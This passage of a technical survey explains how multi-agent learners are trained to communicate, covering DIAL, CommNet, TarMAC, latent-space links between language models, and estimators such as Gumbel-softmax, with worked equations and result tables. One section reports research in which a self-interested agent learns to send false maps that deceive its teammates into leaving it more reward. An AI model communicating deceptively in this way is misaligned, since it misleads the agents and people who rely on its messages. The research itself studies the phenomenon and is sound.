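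A critic therefore makes learning more stable, which can be enough to get a team to use its channel, but the incentive to send informative messages still comes from the reward. A critic does even less to give the agents a common language. Only one agent speaks in the task of Lowe and colleagues, so that task cannot test whether agents come to speak the same code. In the four-state game where both agents speak, an accurate critic would give all 576 perfect solutions the same value, including the 552 in which the agents speak different codes.

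### What each method asks of the agents' owners

A centralised critic needs a record of what every agent saw and did. Lowe and colleagues let an agent learn a model of its partner's policy instead of being given the policy, and this worked just as well in their communication task. But the agent learns that model from the partner's observations and actions, so the partner's owner still has to disclose them. The critic's input also grows at least in proportion to the number of agents.

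Parameter sharing needs no such log in principle, since agents could send only their gradients or weights. But all agents must have the same kinds of inputs and the same set of actions, and they must update together, because copies that go on learning alone become separate learners again. Some researchers nevertheless call parameter sharing decentralised. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, describe "a fully decentralized training setup with shared parameters", and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* applies the label to agents that broadcast their weights. Amato counts any coordination that exists only during learning as centralised, so by his standard both are mislabelled.

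The resulting language is also specific to one set of weights. When Chauhan and Bera paired speakers with listeners from different training runs, using teams that had each solved the air-and-ground task, success fell from 98.0% to 14.4%. An owner can expect a new robot to understand a team with a shared network if it gets a copy of that network, but a robot from another maker would have to learn the language from scratch, even if it had been trained on the same task by the same method.

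## Sending gradients from the listener back to the speaker

Differentiable communication connects the agents' networks during training. When the listener makes an error, backpropagation continues through the message it received and into the speaker's network, which gives the speaker a gradient for how its message should have been different. Giving all agents the same network doesn't provide this feedback on its own. The best-known differentiable communication method is DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), which Foerster and colleagues tested alongside RIAL.

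### DIAL's training loop

A DIAL network outputs an estimated Q-value for each action in the environment, as in RIAL, and a message made of real numbers. The message skips the action-selection step and goes directly into the other agents' networks at the next time step, after a unit adds noise to each number and squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. After training, the same unit turns each number into a single bit instead.

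Take two agents, $i$ and $j$, and write $m_t^i$ for the message from agent $i$ as it arrives. Training then runs as follows:

1. At each time step, every agent's network takes in its observation, its last action and the message from the previous step. It outputs Q-values and a new message. The agent picks its action as in RIAL.
2. When the episode ends, the trainer works backwards from the last step. For each agent it computes the usual Q-learning error, $\delta_t^j = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q^-_{t+1}(a) - Q_t(a_t)$, where $Q^-$ comes from an older copy of the network. At the last step, the target is just the reward.
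3. The message was an input to the listener's network, so the trainer can also compute how the listener's squared error would change if the message were slightly different. This is the derivative $\partial(\delta_{t+1}^j)^2 / \partial m_t^i$.
4. The message may also have changed what the listener said next, and so caused errors further on. The trainer adds these to get the full message gradient:

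$$\mu_t^i = \frac{\partial (\delta_{t+1}^j)^2}{\partial m_t^i} + \mu_{t+1}^j\,\frac{\partial m_{t+1}^j}{\partial m_t^i}$$

5. The trainer multiplies $\mu_t^i$ by $\partial m_t^i/\partial\theta$, the effect of the speaker's weights on its message. It adds the result to the gradient from the speaker's own Q-learning error and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the total error.

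With more than two agents, the gradient for a message is the sum of the gradients from all the listeners. Foerster and colleagues ran 32 episodes in parallel for each update and refreshed the older copy of the network every 100 episodes.

The second term in the formula matters in the riddle of the prisoners and the light switch. If the visitor on day 4 leaves the switch in a misleading position, the visitor on day 5 may pass the mistake on, and the visitor on day 6 may wrongly announce that everyone has been in the room. The error on day 6 then produces a gradient for the day-5 setting of the switch, and the second term carries it back to day 4. A RIAL speaker also learns about distant consequences, but only through value estimates built up over many episodes.

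The gradient is also more specific than a reward. With sixteen possible messages, a RIAL network has sixteen message values, and one step of experience corrects only the value of the message the agent sent. DIAL can encode the same sixteen messages in four numbers, and each step gives a derivative for all four.

In DIAL, the message gradient lowers the listener's prediction error, which isn't quite the same as raising the reward. A message that helps the listener predict an unavoidable loss lowers the error without raising the reward. Usually, though, lowering the error also raises the reward, because a listener that can predict the reward of each action can choose the best one.

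### A game in which reward alone teaches the speaker nothing

Foerster and colleagues explain DIAL's advantage with the small game described earlier, in which agent 1 sees a bit $s_1$ and sends a message, and agent 2 sees a bit $s_2$ and chooses an action $a_2$. The reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}.$$

The reward is the product $zc$ of the speaker's part, $z = (-1)^{s_1}$, and the listener's part, $c = (-1)^{s_2+a_2}$, each of which is +1 or −1. Until the listener's action depends on the message, $c$ is positive as often as negative, so every message has an expected reward of zero.

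To see what a gradient adds, take a much simpler listener than a real network, one that estimates its reward as

$$Q = w\,m\,c.$$

This listener has already worked out how its own bit and action combine. It only has to learn $w$, its sensitivity to the message $m$. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to the message is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(wmc - zc)^2 = (wmc - zc)\,wc = w^2m - wz,$$

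because $c^2 = 1$. The listener's part flips the sign of the error, but it also flips the sign of the listener's response to the message, so the two flips cancel. Suppose the speaker sees $s_1 = 0$ and sends an undecided message, $m = 0$, to a listener with $w = 0.2$:

| Listener's bit | Listener's action | Reward | Gradient at the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
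| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.2 |

Training moves against the gradient, so the message rises when $s_1 = 0$. When $s_1 = 1$, the gradient is +0.2 and the message falls. The speaker has started to send different messages for its two observations, even though the average reward was zero.

If the listener always took the action with the higher Q-value, it would follow the message however small $w$ was, and the reward would also give the speaker a learning signal. But early in training, other errors in the listener's estimates can easily outweigh a faint response to the message. Suppose the listener mistakenly prefers action 0 and adds $b(-1)^{a_2}$ to its estimate, with $b$ larger than $|wm|$. It then takes action 0 whatever the message is, so the average reward is again zero for every message. The gradient still averages $w^2m - wz$, because the extra term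 cancels over the listener's two possible bits. Backpropagation can therefore train the speaker even when the message affects the listener's estimates too weakly to change its action.

At $w = 0$, however, the speaker's gradient is zero, so learning can only start with the listener. The listener's gradient with respect to $w$ is $-zm$, which averages to zero if the messages are unrelated to what the speaker saw. A speaker that sends noise and a listener that ignores it are therefore stuck, as they are under reinforcement learning.

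In practice, random starting weights will hardly ever put a team exactly at this point, but a team may start close to it. Let the speaker's rule be $m = uz$, so that $u$ measures how informative it is. Each update changes the two parameters by

$$\Delta u = \eta\,w(1 - uw), \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,u(1 - uw),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If both start at 0.01 and $\eta = 0.1$, they grow by about 10% per update and take some 24 updates to reach 0.1. If both start at −0.01, they grow just as fast in the other direction and arrive at the opposite code. Nothing in the gradient favours one code over the other, and the starting weights decide between them. If $u$ and $w$ start with exactly opposite values, both shrink towards zero and no code forms.

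### DIAL in the 2016 tests

On the switch riddle with three prisoners, DIAL with shared weights reached the best possible policy substantially faster than RIAL. With four prisoners, it outperformed every other method. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared network, so on this task passing gradients between agents roughly made up for not sharing parameters.

The other two tests used images of handwritten digits. In the first, each agent sees a digit in red or green and can send one bit before both choose between two actions. An agent needs to know whether its partner's digit is odd or even to secure the part of its reward worth 2, and the digit's colour to secure the other part, worth 1. A team that settles on reporting colour has a code that works but earns half as much as the best one. To switch, the team would have to change both how it sends the bit and how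 it interprets it. RIAL fluctuated around poor codes of this kind, and DIAL did substantially better.

The second game was the four-bit digit task that RIAL had failed to learn. DIAL with shared weights reached the best possible score. Foerster and colleagues examined the messages and found that each agent had learned a binary code for the ten digits. The gradient helps because it links the final guess to all four bits.

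Parameter sharing was still crucial for reaching the best code in the digit games. These are small tasks from 2016, and DIAL has done poorly in some later comparisons. But the tasks separate the effect of gradients from that of shared weights, which few later experiments do.

Gradients from the listener also don't push separate networks toward a shared language, because they train each speaker only to suit its listener. If two agents use different codes but understand each other perfectly, there is no error to send back.

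### Averaged messages and attention

DIAL sends short messages that become bits in use. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dropped the bits altogether. In their architecture, CommNet, the agents exchange lists of real numbers in training and in use, often several times before each action. Every agent $j$ has a hidden state $h_j$ and receives the average of the others' states:

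$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} h_k, \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = f(h_j, c_j)$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents and $f$ is a network that all agents share. Since averaging is differentiable, the gradient of an error in one agent's action flows back to the states of all the agents that contributed. The average doesn't depend on the order of the agents, so a listener can't interpret messages differently based on their position in its input. The number of agents can also change from moment to moment.

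The main test was a simulated traffic junction. Up to ten cars drive along fixed routes on a grid. Each car sees only the cells around it and can advance or brake at every step. A run fails if any two cars collide. With the simplest type of network, runs failed 20.6% of the time without communication, 15.8% with discrete symbols trained by reinforcement learning, and 2.2% with CommNet. The gradient may not explain all of this large gain, because a list of 50 real numbers can also carry far more information than one symbol. On a harder map with four junctions, the failure rates were 26.9% without communication, 28.2% with discrete symbols, and 22.5% with CommNet.

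An average has the drawback that an urgent message counts no more than an irrelevant one. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let each listener weight the messages by relevance. A sender broadcasts a signature $k_i$, which can describe the agents the message is for, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. The receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state, and then takes a weighted sum:

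$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n} \exp(q_j \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,v_i$$

The number $d$ is the length of the signature. A car approaching a junction can produce a query that matches the signatures of cars already inside it. Nobody labels which messages are relevant. The gradient passes through the weights $\alpha_{ji}$ as well as the values, so training adjusts both what an agent sends and whose messages a listener uses. Das and colleagues reported these success rates:

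| Method | Easy junction | Hard junctions |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round of messages | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds of messages | 99.9% | 97.1% |

The second round of messages improved results more than attention did. Messages containing a single number worked almost as well as messages containing 64. In another task, four agents searched a large grid for coloured shapes. Attention did no better than averaging when all the agents had the same target, but it raised success from 82.4% to 85.8% when their targets differed.

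*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) later reported better results than both methods. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) added a network to TarMAC that predicts whether an agent needs to ask for messages, which cut communication at the hard junctions by nearly 37%. TarMAC's agents share their weights and train with a centralised critic, so we can't tell from its results how much the gradient between agents would achieve alone.

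### Recent systems and language models

When a paper says that agents learn to communicate "end to end", a gradient doesn't always pass between them. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, use the phrase for two agents that each send a one-bit message and learn from a common reward. Each agent samples its bit at random during training, which ordinarily blocks the gradient. The agents hardly used the channel. When Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0, success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%.

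Teams of language models face the same obstacle, because they normally exchange text and choosing each word is a discrete step. *NeuroMAS* (2026) trains the models with a common reward at the end, without backpropagating through what they write. Models can instead pass on hidden states, the lists of numbers from which a model would otherwise choose its next word. This makes a gradient path possible but doesn't guarantee one. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, the hidden states pass through a trained adapter, but a designer could train such an adapter without sending any error back to the model that produced the hidden states.

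Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, do send gradients all the way through. In one version, a planner, a critic and a solver from three different model families work on a problem in a loop, and only the solver writes text, after the last round. The language models themselves stay frozen. Training adjusts small networks, called links, that convert one model's hidden state $h$ into an input for the next:

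$$R(h) = W_3h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$$

The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are trainable, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first stage trains a separate link inside each model so that the model can take its own hidden states as input. In the second stage, the trainer compares the final answer with the correct one and backpropagates the error through every model and every round. This updates even the links near the start of the loop, based on an error that the solver makes several steps later.

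On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the system scored 66.2%, compared with 61.6% for a version that communicates in text. On a coding test, the scores were 42.9% and 38.7%. The trainable links had 13 million parameters, 0.31% of the number trained in full fine-tuning. The two versions differ in both what the agents exchange and how they learn, so the gradient isn't the only possible reason for the higher scores.

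Each link in this arrangement translates from one particular model to another, much like the separate dictionaries that agents can keep when they know who is speaking. The arrangement therefore doesn't produce a common language in the sense used here. A new model from another family would need new links.

It is less clear whether gradients pass between agents in *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Four agents built on one language model take turns adding to a shared cache of internal numbers, and the last one writes the answer. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients reach every stage. But in the caption to their diagram, the earlier agents build the cache "without gradient updates", and only the last agent's adapter, a small set of added weights, is trained.

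Their most useful comparison is with a text-based team trained on the same data. The two teams tied at 76.7% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On a newer set, the cache-based team won by 56.7% to 50.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30, and on GPQA-Diamond it won by 60.1% to 53.5%. Every agent receives the full question, so these results show how well the agents divide up the reasoning but provide little evidence about agents that have to report what only they can see.

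*LatentMem* (2026) is a borderline case because its task gradient passes through frozen agents into a separate module that composes their memories. Training changes the information this shared module gives the agents, but not how the agents themselves communicate.

### What a gradient path costs

During training, the networks have to behave like one computation, so each agent must keep its intermediate results until the episode ends. The backward pass then goes through the time steps in reverse, and a speaker can't finish its calculation for one step until its listeners have returned their gradients from the step that followed it. If one agent is slow or drops out, the others wait. This coordination is routine in a single simulator but awkward for robots that learn over a radio link.

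Training this way also increases the traffic between agents. A message that takes one bit after training may need a 32-bit number sent forward and another sent back during training, 64 times as much in total. If the channel already carries real numbers, as in TarMAC, sending the gradient back only doubles the traffic. Compression could reduce both figures.

Agents can pass gradients to each other without sharing weights or pooling their observations as a centralised critic does. In principle, two owners could keep their networks private and exchange only messages and message gradients. But these gradients can reveal what the listener has learned. In the small game above, a speaker that sends $m = 0$ gets back the gradient $-wz$. Because the speaker knows $z$, it can work out $w$, which is all the listener has learned.

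### One agent or several

Eccles and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that gradients between agents turn them into a single entity. They add that such models are less realistic and less widely applicable than independent learners. A real listener can't pass the speaker the derivative of its own error. Sukhbaatar and colleagues more or less concede that the agents become a single entity. They note that when all agents receive the same reward, it makes no difference whether each agent is seen as having its own controller or as part of a larger model, and they choose the second view.

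The usual reply is that the agents are separate after training. This is true of DIAL, where each agent runs its own copy of the network and receives only bits from the others. The reply is weaker for CommNet, whose agents exchange hidden states repeatedly before each action, though Das and colleagues point out that each agent still needs only its own state and an average of the messages it receives.

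Both sides are right about different phases. The agents' earlier connection hardly matters if the aim is to build a team that works with a narrow channel, but it means that DIAL can't be used to test whether separate learners can develop a language. The objection also matters in practice when the agents must keep learning in use, because a team that meets new conditions has to reconnect its networks or learn from reward alone.

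Agents trained as a single network can still have different interests. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave each agent its own reward but connected the agents through a shared differentiable channel. They also published example code for this kind of training, which puts all the agents into one central network and keeps their rewards separate because the multi-agent interface of RLlib, a widely used software library, supported only channels that block gradients.

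In the experiments, they first trained a team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then froze the team, replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained that agent. Its update was

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\,A^n\Big],$$

where $\theta^n$ are its weights, $z$ stands for the agents' observations, and $A^n$ measures how much better than expected things went for it. The sum runs over the actions of all the agents. The newcomer's messages affect what the others do, so the gradient passes through their networks and makes the actions that benefit the newcomer more likely.

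The agents had to cover a grid, cover one half of a grid, or reach assigned goals without blocking each other. The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task | Newcomer, unable to send | Newcomer, able to send | Team before the newcomer | Team facing its messages | Team after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Cover one half | 27.6 | 90.9 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
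| Reach goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the newcomer's return by 112% to 229%. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct the team members' observations from their messages. When they applied this network to the newcomer's messages, it produced false maps of the area that the newcomer had covered. The newcomer had learned to send whatever made the others leave more of the grid to it, without being rewarded for lying.

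The newcomer had a large advantage because the team could not learn while the newcomer trained against it. Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its loss, and the newcomer ended up earning less than it had when it sent no messages. In a further test, where the agents did not compete for the same cells, the newcomer's messages made no difference to any agent's return.

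## Making discrete messages trainable by gradients

A listener's gradient can guide the speaker only if a small change in the speaker's output makes a small change in the message. Real channels rarely allow this, since Wi-Fi and Bluetooth carry bits, and a code that people can read needs distinct symbols. Suppose a speaker's network outputs a number $x$ and sends 1 if $x$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving $x$ from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the message unchanged. The derivative of the message with respect to $x$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation multiplies the listener's gradient by that zero, so the speaker learns nothing from it.

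In principle there is an exact solution. If the speaker sends symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $f(i)$ is the listener's loss on receiving it, then the expected loss changes smoothly with the probabilities:

$$\nabla \sum_i p_i f(i) = \sum_i f(i)\,\nabla p_i$$

But computing this requires running the listener once for every possible message. For messages of five symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, that is $10^{20}$ runs. REINFORCE needs only one run per update, for a single sampled message. Its estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples approaches the exact gradient, but single estimates vary so widely that learning is slow. Most alternatives reduce this noise but introduce some bias.

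### DIAL's discretise/regularise unit

DIAL lets agents exchange real numbers during training and bits afterwards. The unit that handles this in Foerster and colleagues' design treats the speaker's output $m$, called its activation, in two ways:

$$\text{training: } \hat m = \text{Logistic}(\mathcal N(m,\sigma)) \qquad\qquad \text{use: } \hat m = 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise, and the logistic function is $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

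The noise makes the speaker's messages easier to turn into bits later. Without it, a speaker could send an activation of 0.01 for a red door and 0.02 for a blue one. The listener could learn to tell them apart perfectly, leaving no error to push them further apart, but both would become a 1 when converted to bits. With $\sigma = 2$, noise changes the sign of an activation of 1 about 31% of the time, an activation of 2 about 16%, an activation of 4 about 2.3% and an activation of 6 about 0.1%. A speaker that uses $+1$ and $-1$ therefore causes frequent errors, and the gradient from those errors moves the two activations away from zero until the noise rarely changes their signs. In the switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues found that activations clustered around the centre without noise during training and formed two separate groups with it.

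"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" describes noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$ as essential for good performance in most of its tests. A rough calculation shows why. The logistic function's output rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the activation increases by about 10. If two activations must be six standard deviations apart to be reliably distinct, $\sigma = 2$ requires a gap of 12, so there is room for only one value at each end, and the channel carries one bit. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the gap is 3, which leaves room for about four values, or two bits, so the speaker can send more in training than the real channel allows.

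Whether it does so depends on the task. Foerster and colleagues varied the number of bits in the game where agents name each other's handwritten digits, which takes four bits to solve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and four bits available, the agents did at least as well after discretisation as in training. With only one bit, they kept about 70% of their training reward, because they had learned to pack extra information into the real-valued message and the threshold removed it. More noise prevented this packing, even where it would have raised the training reward.

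The unit's gradient is exact for the noisy real-valued channel used in training, but it is biased for the real task because the team will use a different channel then. The unit suits messages made of bits if the designer is willing to tune $\sigma$.

### Straight-through estimation

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard threshold in training and changes only the backward pass. The listener receives a real 0 or 1, and backpropagation then treats the threshold as if it had passed $x$ on unchanged:

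$$m = \begin{cases}1 & x>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} := \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It calls the estimator "clearly" biased, but adds that the gradient has the right sign for a single layer, though not necessarily for several.

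Even for a single layer, this is only safe if the loss rises or falls steadily between 0 and 1. Suppose the listener reads the bit as a number and the loss is $f(m) = (m-0.4)^2$. The loss is 0.16 for a 0 and 0.36 for a 1, so the speaker should always send 0. But the slope of the loss is $-0.8$ at $m=0$ and $+1.2$ at $m=1$, so the update raises $x$ after the speaker sends a 0 and lowers it after a 1. Because these updates push the message towards 0.4, which the speaker cannot send, $x$ ends up hovering around the threshold and the speaker switches between the two messages.

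ReinMax, a 2023 estimator, reduces this bias. Its average estimate is the mean of the slopes at the two ends, here $(-0.8+1.2)/2 = 0.2$, which is exactly the difference in loss between the two messages. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) found that its estimates were noisier in one test, with a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through. The paper's two variants of ReinMax reduce this noise, but the sampling they rely on makes an estimator about three times slower. The variants beat ReinMax at training autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it. An encoder and decoder resemble a speaker and listener, but Wang and Bui did not test agents that also have to act on what they hear.

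### Gumbel-softmax

For a vocabulary of more than two symbols, the usual tool is Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, published at the same time as another group. It starts from a way of sampling. Draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each symbol, compute $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and pick the symbol with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This picks each symbol with exactly its probability $p_i$. Picking the largest is still a hard choice, so the method replaces it with a soft one:

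$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The result is a blend of symbols whose weights add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol. Suppose a speaker gives symbols A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random draws are $g = (0.2, 1.1, -0.4)$. B wins the draw, and the listener receives:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
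|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.371 | 0.548 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.675 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At low temperatures, the messages are nearly discrete but the gradients are very noisy. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients but makes the messages less discrete. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that the gradient is unbiased for the blended messages but biased for the discrete ones.

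Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, used this method for agents that move around a plane with coloured landmarks. An agent may have a private goal of getting another agent to go to a particular landmark, and can communicate only with symbols from a vocabulary of 20. All the agents share one policy, and the gradient passes through both the messages and a differentiable simulation of the physical world. Mordatch and Abbeel kept the temperature at 1 throughout training and sampled discrete symbols at test time. The average reward was $-0.332$ in training and $-0.392$ in testing, compared with about $-0.92$ without communication. Switching to discrete symbols lost about a tenth of what communication had gained, which is modest given how blurred messages are at that temperature.

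The loss from switching to discrete symbols can be larger. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained a sender to describe a photograph so that a receiver could pick it out from 128. Messages could be up to 14 symbols long, from a vocabulary of 10,000. With plain Gumbel-softmax, success fell by up to 20% after the switch. They say this is because blended symbols can carry much more information than single ones, and because the receiver reads the message one symbol at a time, so small differences from training can build up.

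They therefore used the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, also due to Jang and colleagues, which combines the two ideas. The listener receives the hard choice, and only the backward pass uses the blend, so messages are discrete in training as well as in use. However, the gradient has less theory behind it. The 2020 paper notes that straight-through estimators are not known to be unbiased for any objective, not even a blended one.

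To see whether this mattered, Havrylov and Titov estimated the angle between the straight-through gradient and the true one. After 400 updates the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99% of the time, so a small step along the estimate would nearly always have reduced the loss. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates as the straight-through method and mostly ended with lower success. It did better only when messages were a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that in this easier setting an unbiased gradient matters more than a less noisy one. This is consistent with how REINFORCE learns about messages, which is by sampling them, since adding a second symbol increases the number of possible messages from 10,000 to $10^{8}$. The straight-through method converged faster with longer messages.

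Gumbel-softmax can also replace DIAL's own unit when messages aren't binary. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* for agents that have no separate channel and must signal through their actions, such as which hint to give in the card game Hanabi. Their framework averaged 24.91 points out of 25 in Hanabi, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning method. Gumbel-softmax may not account for much of the gain, because one version of the framework trains on an ordinary channel first and then uses a mapping from a logic puzzle that lets one action inform several partners.

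### Randomised encoding

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, found a way to send a discrete message and still get an unbiased gradient. The speaker and listener share a stream of random numbers. Say the speaker wants to send a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and has $M$ possible messages, so that each message covers an interval of width $\delta = 1/M$. One transmission works like this:

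1. Both agents take the next random number $\epsilon$ from their shared stream, which is uniform between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$.
2. The speaker adds it to $z$ and sends the index of the interval in which the sum falls, $m = \lfloor (z+\epsilon)/\delta \rfloor$. (At the ends of the scale the index wraps round.)
3. The listener takes the middle of that interval and subtracts the same random number, $\hat z = \delta(m+\tfrac12) - \epsilon$.

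With four messages, $\delta$ is 0.25. Let $z = 0.40$. If $\epsilon = 0.05$, then $z + \epsilon$ is 0.45, the speaker sends 1, and the listener computes $0.375 - 0.05 = 0.325$. If $\epsilon = 0.12$, the sum is 0.52, the speaker sends 2, and the listener computes $0.625 - 0.12 = 0.505$. Over all values of $\epsilon$, the listener's error $e$ is noise distributed uniformly between $-0.125$ and $0.125$, whatever $z$ is. The listener therefore receives $\hat z = z + e$. The derivative of $\hat z$ with respect to $z$ is 1, so the listener's gradient passes to the speaker unchanged.

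Real channels also corrupt messages, often in unknown ways that depend on the message. Freed and colleagues deal with this by having the speaker relabel the messages with a random permutation, which the listener undoes. A corrupted message is then equally likely to decode to any of the wrong messages, so the errors no longer depend on what the speaker meant. In this version, $z$ is a point on a circle, which removes the jump at the ends of the scale. The gradient remains unbiased even though the agents don't know the error rate.

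They tested both versions on pairs of agents that could send each other 40 bits per step. In one task, each agent saw only its partner's goal on a ten-by-ten grid. With a clean channel, the agents learned nearly as fast as agents exchanging real numbers. When the channel flipped 10% of the zeros and 5% of the ones, they learned more slowly and ended up somewhat worse, while agents that learned their messages by reinforcement failed completely. In another task, where the agents had to search for their goals, the discrete version got stuck at a solution that agents with real-valued messages escaped. With a noisy channel, neither learning method made much progress on that task.

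The agents must keep their shared random stream synchronised for as long as they communicate, even after training. This goes further than agreeing on random seeds during training, which Amato already calls a grey area. If the agents lose synchronisation, the basic version only loses some precision, but with relabelling the listener would decode nonsense. The method could help with another drawback of differentiable communication. Freed and colleagues propose sending the listener's gradient back over the same discrete channel with the same encoding, which would let agents train under the conditions they will work in, but they had not yet tried this.

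*Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to numbers of any size and let agents learn how many bits to use. Numbers near zero get short codes and large numbers get long ones. Training adds a penalty of $\log_2(2|z|/\delta + 1)$ for each number $z$ sent. This penalty is an upper bound on the code's expected length and has a usable derivative.

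In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six squares on a grid was the goal. The speaker learned to use shorter messages for more common goals, averaging 0.25 bits for a goal that came up 51.5% of the time and 15.98 bits for one that came up 0.3% of the time. But the code was inefficient, averaging 4.75 bits when a fixed code for six goals needs three and the theoretical minimum was 1.81. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with a six-bit fixed code for all 64 squares, which includes 58 that were never goals.

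On larger tasks, including the traffic junction, they added the method to four existing systems and reduced communication by between one and five orders of magnitude, mostly with equal or better success. Those reductions are measured against a high baseline of 32 bits per number, so the comparison with straight-through rounding to a fixed number of bits is more informative. On a hard pursuit task, learned precision raised the success of two systems by over 155% and 75% relative to straight-through rounding. For TarMAC at the hard junction, straight-through rounding was competitive. Many of these results have wide error margins, with five runs for each system.

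### The methods side by side

Most of these methods were first tested on different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) tests five of them in the same DIAL-style agents. One of the five, a straight-through version of DIAL's unit, was new. It adds noise to $x$ and sends the resulting hard bit, but computes the gradient as if it had sent $\text{Logistic}(x + \text{noise})$.

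In the simplest task, each agent receives a number, sends one message, and says whether all the agents got the same number. The team scores a point for each agent that is right. A second version flips a random bit in half of the messages. The speaker–listener task is Lowe and colleagues' landmark task. The table gives average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | DIAL's unit | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | DIAL's unit, straight-through | Gumbel-softmax, straight-through |
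|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker–listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker–listener, centralised critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

Plain straight-through estimation was by far the fastest on the first task, coming close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, before the other methods had begun to improve. The other methods all add noise, and their agents could not communicate reliably until their activations had grown large enough to outweigh the noise.

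With bit errors, the same lack of noise seems to have kept the straight-through agents from learning to communicate. The agents had to learn an error-correcting code, using three bits to send what would otherwise fit in one. All four noisy methods found such a code, though the two Gumbel versions left a few messages ambiguous. The straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers and scored 5.14 out of 10, about the same as guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise during training helps agents explore different codes.

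They recommend the straight-through version of DIAL's unit as the only method that never failed, partly because DIAL's original unit did badly on a further task with several listeners. That is generous given the third row, where the recommended method's −30.0 is much closer to the worst result than to the best. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022) had concluded from an earlier and smaller set of tasks, in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that no method was best everywhere, and this still seems the safer conclusion.

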